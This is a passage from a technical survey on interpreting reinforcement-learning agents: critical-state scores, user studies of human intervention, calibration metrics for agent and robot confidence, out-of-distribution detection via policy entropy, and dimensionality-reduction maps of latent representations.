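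The entropy threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. In the toy episode, a threshold of 0.7 nats flags only step 1. After the weights double, the same threshold flags all three steps, although the greedy actions have not changed. Huang and colleagues avoided a fixed threshold in their driving study by taking the most critical 10% of recorded states. But this method always finds some critical states, even for an agent whose choices never matter.

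HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir for summarising an agent's behaviour to people, ranks states by the best Q-value minus the worst. IxDRL uses the same difference as its riskiness score for value-based agents. The table compares this difference with the value rule and the action gap in three invented states with four actions each.

| Q-values | Best minus second best (action gap) | Best minus average (Huang and colleagues) | Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) |
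|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| (10, 5, 5, 5) | 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

In the top row, three actions are safe and one is disastrous. HIGHLIGHTS scores this state as high as the one in the bottom row, where only one action is good. The value rule ranks it last because a random action there is usually harmless. HIGHLIGHTS is better for finding states where some mistake would be catastrophic, and the value rule is better for finding states where most mistakes would be harmful.

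The value rule uses an average over actions, so its score depends on which actions are available. If the cliff state had six more safe actions, its score would fall from 2.5 to 1, though the cliff would be just as close. HIGHLIGHTS uses the Q-value of the worst action, which a trained agent rarely takes, so that estimate may be based on very little data.

All these rules also use the agent's own outputs. If an agent never learned that red lights matter, its Q-values at a red light will be nearly equal and none of the rules will flag that state. A more direct test needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. The analyst replaces the agent's action with a random one for one step, lets the policy finish the episode, and compares the return with those of undisturbed runs from the same state. If the return drops more in flagged states than in unflagged ones, the score predicts importance.

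### Two user studies of critical states

Huang and colleagues tested whether critical states help people judge an agent. Someone who knows the task can look at the states flagged as critical and notice that an important situation is missing, a harmless one is included, or the agent chooses the wrong action. A supervisor can then take control in dangerous situations unlike any of the flagged states.

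Their first study asked 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about an agent that plays Pong. There were six groups. Five saw a set of critical states that Huang and colleagues had put together by hand, with at most one error in each set:

- no error
- a critical state missing
- a mildly unnecessary state included
- a clearly unnecessary state included
- a wrong action in a critical state

The sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six game positions and said whether they would take control from the agent. Before seeing anything about the agent, participants had agreed that only two of the six positions were critical.

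Compared with people who saw the correct set, people who saw the wrong action trusted the agent less, were less willing to deploy it, and were more likely to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Missing or unnecessary states did not significantly lower these ratings.

In all groups, people tended to take control in the two critical positions and leave the agent alone in the others. Almost half of the group that saw the correct set took control in a critical position, although they had seen the agent act correctly in similar ones. With 72 people in six groups, that is probably five or six people. The group that saw only the win rate tended to take control more often, so seeing the correct states may have reduced unnecessary intervention, but a lot remained.

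In the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two SAC policies to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway, one for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. The policies crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps and once per 640, but the less trained policy failed in some simple situations that the other could handle.

To choose which states to show, they recorded 10,000 steps from each policy, divided the steering range into 200 actions, and kept the most critical 10% of states by the value rule. Many of these states were near-duplicates, so they grouped the states into ten clusters by last-hidden-layer representation and showed the most critical state from each.

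Sixty people in three groups each judged both policies. One group saw the ten critical states, one saw randomly chosen states, and one watched a minute of driving. The group that saw critical states was significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), and the other two groups were not. The critical-states group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

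People who saw critical states also took control from each policy less often than the other groups did. For the worse policy this is a mixed result, because it could not handle at least two of the test situations. The study is encouraging evidence that critical states help people tell agents apart, but it compares only one pair of policies on one task, and it doesn't show that seeing critical states leads people to trust each agent the right amount.

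### Measuring calibration

To check a score's calibration, let $C$ be the confidence reported for an episode, and let $Y$ be 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

For example, of all the episodes with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should succeed.

A reliability diagram shows how close an agent comes to this. The analyst sorts episodes into bins by confidence and plots each bin's success rate against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of episodes in each bin:

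$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of episodes in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of episodes, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's success rate and average confidence. An invented record of 100 spacecraft landings illustrates the calculation.

| Episodes | Average confidence | Successes | Success rate | Distance | Contribution to ECE |
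|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13. With all 100 episodes in a single bin, it would be 0.11, because the slight underconfidence in the top row would cancel some of the overconfidence in the others. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins.

A score can also have a low ECE without distinguishing successes from failures. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a score that always equals the overall success rate has an ECE of zero. In the landing example, a constant score of 0.70 would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for choosing which landings to abort.

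Two other measures help catch this. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a constant score and 1 for perfect separation. If every landing has its bin's average confidence, the AUROC in the example is 0.62.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it depends on both calibration and separation. The landing scores have a Brier score of 0.219, slightly worse than the 0.210 for a constant confidence of 0.70. Replacing each bin's confidence with its success rate lowers the Brier score to 0.200. The original scores therefore contained some information about success, but miscalibration outweighed its benefit. A fair test of the replacement would need new episodes,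 since the success rates came from these.

### Calibration in robot policies

An action probability describes one step, but success is usually judged over a whole episode. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether action probabilities predict episode success in robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. These policies learn from demonstrations instead of trial and error, but like a discrete PPO agent they use a softmax to assign probabilities to possible actions. One of them, OpenVLA, splits each command into seven parts, such as wrist rotation and opening the gripper, and chooses the most probable value for each. Its confidence score is the average probability of the seven chosen values.

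Zollo and Zemel tested four such models on simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They used four sets of tasks with 500 trials each and also tested compressed versions of OpenVLA, for a total of 22 combinations of model and task set. They measured confidence before the robot's first movement, when a warning would be most useful.

Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, it tended to be lower on tasks where the robot succeeded more often. The other two models showed no clear pattern. One of them, NORA, succeeded in 96% of trials on one set of tasks but had an ECE of 0.210. Because only 4% of trials failed, overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that error, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Treating NORA's low confidence scores as warnings of failure would therefore have produced many false alarms.

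Zollo and Zemel also replaced each trial's confidence with the average for its model and task set, and the Brier score generally changed little. By that measure, knowing the confidence for each trial added little to knowing the average.

In six combinations that Zollo and Zemel followed through time, the score's calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. Average confidence also tended to differ most between successful and failed trials near the middle. They attribute the late decline to robots sometimes having a clear next move after success has become impossible. For example, a robot that has knocked over a bottle may assign a high probability to reaching for it, even if it can no longer finish the task.

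In one trial, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the robot touched a wine bottle that it went on to knock over. A rule that halts the robot when confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage could have stopped it in time. But the same rule would have interrupted another trial that ended in success. It also measured progress as a share of the episode's final length, which nobody knows until the episode ends.

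Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to improve calibration without changing the robot's actions. One was to rephrase the instruction 20 times and average the resulting confidence scores. For OpenVLA, this cut ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on one set of tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on another. ECE barely changed for the other three models. On one set of tasks, only 13% of the rephrasings led to exactly the same first movement as the original instruction. The differences were often slight, but they mean that the average includes confidence in actions the robot never took.

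The other remedy builds on Platt scaling, which uses recorded outcomes to fit a curve from raw confidence to probability of success:

$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fitted numbers. A single curve with positive $\alpha$ keeps episodes in the same order, so it can correct the level of confidence but not its ability to separate successes from failures. Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate curve for each part of the motor command, because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between parts. This lowered ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single curve. All these results come from simulated tasks close to the ones the models trained on, and a fitted curve may stop working when conditions change.

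### A controller with 729 actions

Some action probabilities are on the wrong scale to estimate success. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) describes a controller that sets up a language model for each task by choosing among 729 configurations, which differ in features such as prompt style and number of planning steps. Paul ran two kinds of controller for a total of 240 episodes, one that estimated the value of each configuration and one that learned a softmax policy directly.

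Average confidence in the chosen configuration was 0.0014 for both controllers, but their success rates were 0.64 and 0.58. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.607, about the same as the success rate, because confidence was close to zero. A rule that triggered a request for human help whenever confidence was low would have triggered one in practically every episode.

Paul traces this to the number of actions. When 729 configurations have nearly equal scores, each gets a probability of about 1/729, or 0.0014. Each run lasted only 60 episodes, so the controller could try at most 8% of the configurations. Many configurations may also have worked about equally well, which would allow the controller to succeed often without strongly preferring any one of them.

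More training might not have fixed the scale of the confidence scores from the controller that estimated values. If one configuration were worth 1 and the other 728 were worth 0, a softmax would give the best one a probability of only 0.004 at a temperature of 1, but 0.97 at a temperature of 0.1. Paul suggests fitting the temperature to held-out episodes, or using the difference in estimated value between the two best configurations, but tested neither. The value difference would avoid the problem of 729 competing actions, but it would also measure preference, so it would need its own comparison with outcomes.

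### Overconfidence from maximising reward

Reinforcement learning can also push confidence too high. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The policy with the highest expected return always takes the first action, so it has a confidence of 1 and a success rate of 0.6. Its choice is right, but reading its action probability as a chance of success would overestimate that chance by 40 percentage points.

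An entropy bonus softens the preference but does not calibrate it. The better action gets a probability of 0.73 when the bonus weight $\alpha$ is 0.1, and more than 0.999 when it is 0.01. The probability would happen to equal 0.6 only at a weight of about 0.25.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a stronger claim about language models that train on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a complete response $y$ to a problem $x$, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Expected reward is then the total probability of the correct responses:

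$$J = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Ma and colleagues claim that, without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. Their proof treats the choice of probabilities as a linear programme and uses the fact that such a programme has an optimal solution at a corner of the allowed region. Each corner is a policy that gives one response a probability of 1.

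That proof shows that a concentrated policy can be optimal, but it doesn't show that every optimal policy is concentrated. If a problem has two correct responses, giving each a probability of 0.5 also earns an expected reward of 1, and so does any other split between them. The claim holds as stated only when there is exactly one correct response, which is unlikely if a response includes all the reasoning that leads to the answer.

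Training may still favour concentration, for a different reason. In a softmax policy with one logit $z_y$ per response, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - J\bigr)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. Then $J$ is 0.8, and the gradients are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. Both correct responses gain, but the more probable one gains more, so its lead grows. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. The split between the correct responses therefore depends on where training started and when it stopped, even though the reward treats them as equally good.

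Concentrating probability on a correct response isn't overconfidence by itself, so Ma and colleagues need a further step to explain confident wrong answers. A network's logits change continuously with its input, so a very strong preference on a training problem carries over to similar problems. A small change to the problem, such as a single different digit, can still change the correct answer, and the model may then be confident and wrong. This step is plausible, but it assumes that training has made the preference extreme and that the network does not react strongly to that small change.

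Their measurements clearly support the claim that confidence rose, but not the claim that calibration got worse. During training of one model, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They report that overconfidence rose too, using a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their definition, that measure is one part of ECE and can't be larger than it. Yet on one set of competition problems, they report an overconfidence of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370. Meanwhile, ECE based on the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 on average over five sets of problems, as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%.

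### Confidence scores after further training

Training can also reward calibration directly. In some recent work, a language model writes a confidence number after its answer and gets more reward when that number is close to the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that this can improve average calibration without teaching the model which answers are wrong. Before such training, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. After training, the model they trained had a lower ECE, but its AUROC had not improved. One possible reason is that an option's softmax gradient is proportional to its probability, so a model that almost never writes a low number has little chance to learn when to use one.

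Another approach is to train a separate estimator to predict from a model's activity whether its answer will be correct. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted six estimators to a language model, then applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning had taught it to use tools. Four lost between 12% and 34% of their AUROC on a set of factual questions. The largest drop was from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. One estimator stayed about the same and one improved.

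Agreement between repeated answers was a more robust predictor. Ren and colleagues sampled several short answers from the same point in a run and found that more consistent answers were still more likely to be correct after training. The same check might work for other agents whose simulator can replay a state. The result is also a reason to retest calibration after any further training, because an estimator fitted to one checkpoint may fail on the next.

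### Policy entropy as a test of familiarity

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested whether entropy can flag out-of-distribution states, which are unlike those the agent met in training. They reasoned that good play usually requires a definite action, so training should lower entropy in familiar states. If entropy stays higher in unfamiliar states, a threshold can separate the two. They call this detector PEOC.

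They tested it with PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game that can generate endless levels. Each agent trained on four levels for 2.5 million steps. Of 40 training runs, 8 produced an agent that reached the maximum return, and they tested only those agents. Each test used about 10,000 states from the training levels and 10,000 from newly generated levels. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random state from a new level has higher entropy than a random state from a training level.

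| Detector | Median AUROC over 8 agents |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| Policy entropy after training | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |

The last three rows are general-purpose detectors that Sedlmeier and colleagues fitted to game images from the training levels. Policy entropy beat them only when it was computed from the network saved after the first of 150 updates, when the agent had barely begun to learn the game. The finished agent's entropy had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.76, which Sedlmeier and colleagues call unreliable.

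The successful detector therefore did not measure the confidence of the finished agent, which is the one people would use. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features, which help to distinguish levels, and later relies mainly on features that matter for playing well. Their results confirm that entropy fell on the training levels, but the finished agent's weak AUROC suggests that it often fell on new levels too, contrary to the original reasoning.

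The labels may explain some of the overlap. They counted every state from a new level as unfamiliar, but a gap or an enemy in a new level can look much like one in a training level. An agent that has learned to jump over gaps in general has good reason to be confident at a new one. Sedlmeier and colleagues note that it would be more useful to distinguish new states that the policy can handle from those it can't.

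### What later benchmarks found

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) used a stricter test of unfamiliarity. They changed the physics of two control tasks and corrupted the images in Pong, then kept only the changes that made the trained agent fail. They compared ensembles with two methods that run one network several times and measure how much the outputs vary. One method switches off random units on each run (dropout), and the other switches off random weights (DropConnect). They did not test policy entropy.

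On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an ensemble detected a pole four times the usual length with an average AUROC of 0.88 over five trials. On Pong, an ensemble reached 0.91 for one level of motion blur but only 0.63 for one level of pixelation. On Pendulum, where the action is continuous, the ensemble's best result was 0.62, compared with 0.73 for dropout. Ensembles were the best method overall but still missed many of the changes that made agents fail.

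Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier benchmarks mostly used constant changes, such as different gravity, or noise that was independent at each step. A smudge on a camera lens, however, causes related errors in successive frames. The researchers created environments where the noise at each step depended on the noise before it, and found that leading detectors failed to identify it.

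Those detectors predict the next state and treat a large prediction error as a warning. Related errors may have only a small effect on any one prediction, so no single step looks unusual. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector performed better. It calculates statistics over a stretch of observations, such as how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. A confidence score for a single state can also miss related errors, because it contains no information about the order of states.

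### How a network can be confident in an unfamiliar state

Training adjusts a network's outputs on the states the agent visits, but does not specify what they should be on other states. Suppose a lander can fire its left or right engine, and its only input $x$ is its horizontal position relative to the landing pad, which ranges from −1 to 1 in training. If the network learns a logit difference of $4x$, the preferred engine has a probability of 0.98 at the edge of that range. At $x = 10$, the logit difference is 40 and the probability is practically 1. The network extends the pattern it learned, although the right decision at that distance might be to abandon the landing.

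The softmax can't represent a decision to take none of the actions unless "none" is included as an action. The probabilities of the available actions must add up to 1, so if one logit is much larger than the others, its action gets nearly all the probability, even if every available action is bad.

An unfamiliar state can also produce very low confidence. If a heavily blurred image weakened the toy policy's activity to $h = (0.1, 0.1)$, the normalised entropy would be 0.99. Entropy would look like an excellent detector of unfamiliar states if it were tested only on that kind of blur, but useless if it were tested only on strong, unusual inputs, which is one reason to test a detector on several kinds of change.

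An entropy bonus doesn't solve the problem, since training applies it only in states the agent visits. It can change the entropy in other states through shared weights, but nothing requires the entropy there to be high.

A confidence score also fails when the network discards whatever is new about a state. If an unfamiliar obstacle has no effect on $h$, no score computed from $h$ can detect it, whether it uses entropy, the action gap, or distance from previous latent representations. Detecting the obstacle would require using the observation itself or an earlier layer that still responds to it.

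## Mapping latent representations in two dimensions

A confidence score reduces each latent representation $h$ to one number, so two very different representations can get the same score. A latent map keeps more of the difference by plotting each recorded state as a point in two dimensions, where similar representations should appear close together. Analysts use these maps to look for groups of states that a network represents similarly, and for clues about what the states in each group have in common.

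### From activations to a picture

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the agent and save $h$ at every time step. A record of 120,000 steps from a layer with 512 units makes a table with 120,000 rows and 512 columns.
2. Decide whether to rescale, average or leave out any rows.
3. Apply a dimensionality reduction method, which replaces the 512 numbers in each row with two coordinates.
4. Plot the points and colour them by something else in the record, such as the action, the reward or the position within the episode.
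5. Look up the observations behind each group of points.

Step 2 can remove the information an analyst is looking for. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) optionally rescales every vector to the same length, which emphasises direction over size. In the toy policy, this would put the representation from step 1, (1, 1), at the same point as the strange (10, 10). *S2A2* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects with the help of sound, averages a sequence of vectors from each decision into one, so its maps can't show differences within a sequence.

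For some choices of colour in step 4, points of the same colour are almost guaranteed to gather together, even though the reduction method never receives the colours. In a DQN, every Q-value is a linear function of $h$, so two nearly identical representations have nearly identical Q-values whether or not the network has learned anything. Smooth shading by estimated value, or solid patches of one greedy action, is therefore weak evidence of learning. Colours that represent something measured outside the network, such as the position of a ball or the return that the agent went on to earn, are more informative.

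### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the representations vary most and discards the others. With $\bar h$ as the average of the $N$ recorded representations, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

PCA takes the two eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and uses them as the axes of the map:

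$$y_i = \bigl(u_1^\top (h_i - \bar h),\; u_2^\top (h_i - \bar h)\bigr)$$

Each eigenvalue is the variance along its own direction. The sum of the two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them is the share of the variance that the map keeps.

The toy episode has the representations (1, 1), (0.8, 1.1) and (0.5, 1.3). Their main direction, $u_1 = (0.86, -0.52)$, accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so one number per step preserves almost everything about this short path. The three steps lie at 0.27, 0.05 and −0.31 along this direction.

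A PCA projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Points that lie far apart on the map are therefore at least that far apart in latent space, but points that overlap may differ in a direction that PCA discarded.

PCA finds the directions in which $h$ varies most, whether or not they affect the agent's choice. Both axes of a PCA map could be directions in which $h$ can move without changing any action's score.

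### t-SNE and UMAP

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) tries to keep each point's neighbours instead of its distances. It first turns the distances from point $i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The analyst chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm finds the $\sigma_i$ that produces it. Perplexity is defined as 2 to the power of the entropy of these probabilities in bits. Suppose three other points lie at distances 1, 2 and 5 from a given point. With $\sigma_i = 1$, their probabilities are 0.818, 0.182 and almost zero, which gives a perplexity of 1.6. With $\sigma_i = 2$, they are 0.576, 0.396 and 0.029, and the perplexity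 rises to 2.2.

The algorithm averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j\mid i} + p_{i\mid j})/2N$, and defines matching probabilities for the points $y_i$ on the map:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE then moves the points on the map to reduce $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, where $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ measure how similar points $i$ and $j$ are in the latent space and on the map, respectively. The largest penalties come from true neighbours that end up far apart on the map. Two dimensions have much less room than 512, but $q_{ij}$ falls slowly with distance, so moderately distant points can spread out instead of crowding together.

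*UMAP* (2018) derives uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) from topology. The method begins with a graph that joins each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. A point's nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and the weights of the others fall with distance. If the weight from $i$ to $j$ is 0.5 and the weight from $j$ to $i$ is 0.8, their link has a combined weight of $0.5 + 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$.

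UMAP then looks for a layout whose own weights match the graph. If $v_{ij}$ is a link's weight in latent space and $w_{ij}$ is its weight on the map, the quantity to minimise, as *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) sets it out, is

$$\sum_{i\neq j} v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}$$

The left-hand term pulls linked points together and the right-hand term pushes unlinked points apart. UMAP and t-SNE are closely related. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work in which changing one t-SNE setting, exaggeration, produced a range of two-dimensional maps that included UMAP's.

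### PaCMAP

Pairwise controlled manifold approximation projection (PaCMAP) also tries to keep the rough overall layout. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, introduced it. The algorithm selects three kinds of pairs:

- Near pairs join each point to its nearest neighbours, after an adjustment for how densely packed the points are.
- Mid-near pairs join it to points at a moderate distance. For each pair, the algorithm draws six points at random and keeps the second closest.
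- Further pairs join it to randomly chosen points that are not neighbours.

With ten near pairs per point, the default ratios give five mid-near pairs and 20 further pairs. If $d$ is the distance between two points on the map and $\tilde d = d^2 + 1$, the loss is

$$L = w_{NB}\sum_{\text{near}}\frac{\tilde d}{10+\tilde d} + w_{MN}\sum_{\text{mid-near}}\frac{\tilde d}{10000+\tilde d} + w_{FP}\sum_{\text{further}}\frac{1}{1+\tilde d}$$

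The constants determine the range over which each kind of pair matters. These are the contributions of a single pair before weighting:

| Distance on the map | Near | Mid-near | Further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

The term for near pairs has almost levelled off at a distance of 10, so neighbours that start far apart barely attract each other. The term for mid-near pairs is still growing at a distance of 100, so it can pull distant parts of the map into place. The term for further pairs matters only at short distances, where it keeps points that are not neighbours from crowding together.

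The algorithm starts from a PCA layout and changes the weights as it runs. Over the first 100 iterations, $w_{MN}$ falls from 1,000 to 3 while $w_{NB}$ stays at 2. Both weights are 3 for the next 100. For the last 250, $w_{NB}$ is 1 and $w_{MN}$ is 0, which leaves only local adjustments. The further-pair weight $w_{FP}$ is 1 throughout.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on data with a known shape, including a three-dimensional model of a mammoth. t-SNE produced clusters that don't exist in the model and UMAP did not preserve the overall shape well, while PaCMAP seemed to preserve both the overall shape and the fine detail. Because the mammoth model has only three dimensions, this test doesn't show how much of the layout of a 512-dimensional representation the methods can preserve in two dimensions.

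| Method | What it tries to keep | Settings that change the picture |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Directions with the most variance | Centring, the scale of each column, which components to plot |
| t-SNE | Each point's neighbour probabilities | Perplexity, exaggeration, starting positions, learning rate, random seed |
| UMAP | A weighted graph of nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours, minimum spacing on the map, number of iterations, random seed |
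| PaCMAP | Near neighbours and the rough layout | Number of neighbours, ratios between kinds of pair, starting positions, random seed |

The starting positions of the points can matter more than the choice of method. Wang and colleagues found that TriMap, a rival method, had seemed good at preserving overall layout mainly because it starts from PCA. A critical review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), finds that users of these methods still lack clear guidance, so a caption should list the settings.

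### Reading neighbourhoods, distances and gaps

Neighbourhoods are the most reliable part of a t-SNE, UMAP or PaCMAP plot because each method is designed to preserve them. Cluster sizes, the distances between clusters and the empty space around them are much less reliable.

t-SNE chooses a separate $\sigma_i$ for each point. If a cluster were ten times as wide, the widths of its points would grow about tenfold as well, and the neighbour probabilities within it would stay about the same. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally large.

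The separation between clusters can be just as misleading, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $p_{j\mid i}$ by the same factor, which cancels. Neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4 therefore get the same probabilities as neighbours at 101 and 104, even though the actual distances are 1 and 2 in the first case and almost equal, at 10.05 and 10.20, in the second. Using this property, Bergam and colleagues prove that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce the same picture as data with strong ones. They also built a dataset with far weaker clusters than a real set of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE picture was hard to tell from the original.

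t-SNE is also bad at showing outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it can't place one point far away from all the others, and in their tests distant outliers often landed inside clusters. An unfamiliar state could therefore appear in the middle of a familiar group, so a t-SNE map is a poor way to look for one.

Some of these results come from deliberately constructed data, and they don't mean that every cluster is false. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE keeps clusters separate when they are round and well separated in latent space. But clusters that appear separate on the map weren't necessarily well separated in latent space.

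Empty space on the map may appear because the projection method pushes points apart or because no states were recorded there. Neither cause means that the agent could not reach such states. For example, an agent that always turns left at a junction leaves a gap where the states to the right would be.

Even the neighbourhoods on a two-dimensional map may be wrong, so they need checking. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed small number of dimensions can keep neighbours close and everything else apart. A simple check is to count how many of each point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the full latent space are also among its $k$ nearest on the map. If only four out of ten match on average, most of the apparent neighbours on the map are artefacts of the projection.

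### Maps of Atari agents

DQN's creators had already applied t-SNE to its activations, and *Graying the black box*, by Tom Zahavy, Nir Baram and Shie Mannor, took the approach much further. Saulières's survey lists only three entries under latent space visualisation, and two of them are earlier reports of this work.

Zahavy and colleagues trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded 120,000 states, reduced the 512 last-layer activations for each state to 50 numbers with PCA, and then applied t-SNE. They coloured the points by estimated value, by time and by features extracted from the game by hand. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks at the top of the screen, these features included the ball's position and direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel through the bricks. Clicking on a point displayed the corresponding game screen.

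In the Breakout map, one group of clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered this group, it stayed there until the tunnel was complete. It then moved to another group, where clusters differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a two-level policy of digging a tunnel and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

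In Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers and must surface for air, the clusters separated by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. In Pacman, they separated by the number of bricks left to eat.

The maps also helped to find faults. Colouring the Breakout map by time showed that the agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, as the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting them. The first states of each episode formed separate groups and had wrong value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the cause was the blank frames that stand in for missing history at the start of a game, and suggested repeating a real frame instead.

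They conclude more broadly that the network had learned to group states in a hierarchy, which they believe explains DQN's success. The maps are weaker evidence for this, because the hierarchy could come from the game rather than the network. The ball can't normally get above the bricks until there is a way through, so any agent that digs a tunnel goes through the same stages in the same order. In Pacman, the number of bricks left is visible on the screen, so a network that only preserved visual similarity might also separate those states.

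One cluster of Breakout states counts against that explanation. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and these states formed a separate cluster with values as high as those of the finished-tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. The high values do suggest that the agent had learned what happens after the ball gets through, but the separate cluster is harder to interpret without a map of the screens themselves.

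### Successful and failed robot rollouts

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used latent maps to compare success with failure. They used reinforcement learning to improve a robot model called π0. A trainable actor produced a latent vector for each short stretch of movement, and the frozen π0 model turned that vector into motor commands.

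The mapped vectors came from three sources: the policy before reinforcement learning, failed rollouts after partial training, and successful rollouts after extended training. In both the PCA and t-SNE plots, the successful rollouts clustered in a compact region, while the other two groups were more spread out. The successful vectors also varied less along most of their individual dimensions, a comparison that doesn't depend on either plot.

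The main problem is that the successful rollouts came from a later stage of training than the failed ones. Lyu and colleagues report in the same paper that the policy's vectors became more concentrated as training went on. Training stage alone could therefore produce the compact region, even if successful and failed rollouts looked identical at every stage. A fairer comparison would take both from a single checkpoint, with the same task and starting positions.

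The result is also limited as evidence about latent representations in general. The maps show the vectors that the actor outputs to π0, not the hidden-layer activations that produced them, and all the rollouts took place in simulation. Even a fair comparison would be useful as a warning only if the groups separated before the failure became obvious, since a robot that has dropped an object will produce different vectors from one that is still holding it.

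### Structure in an untrained network

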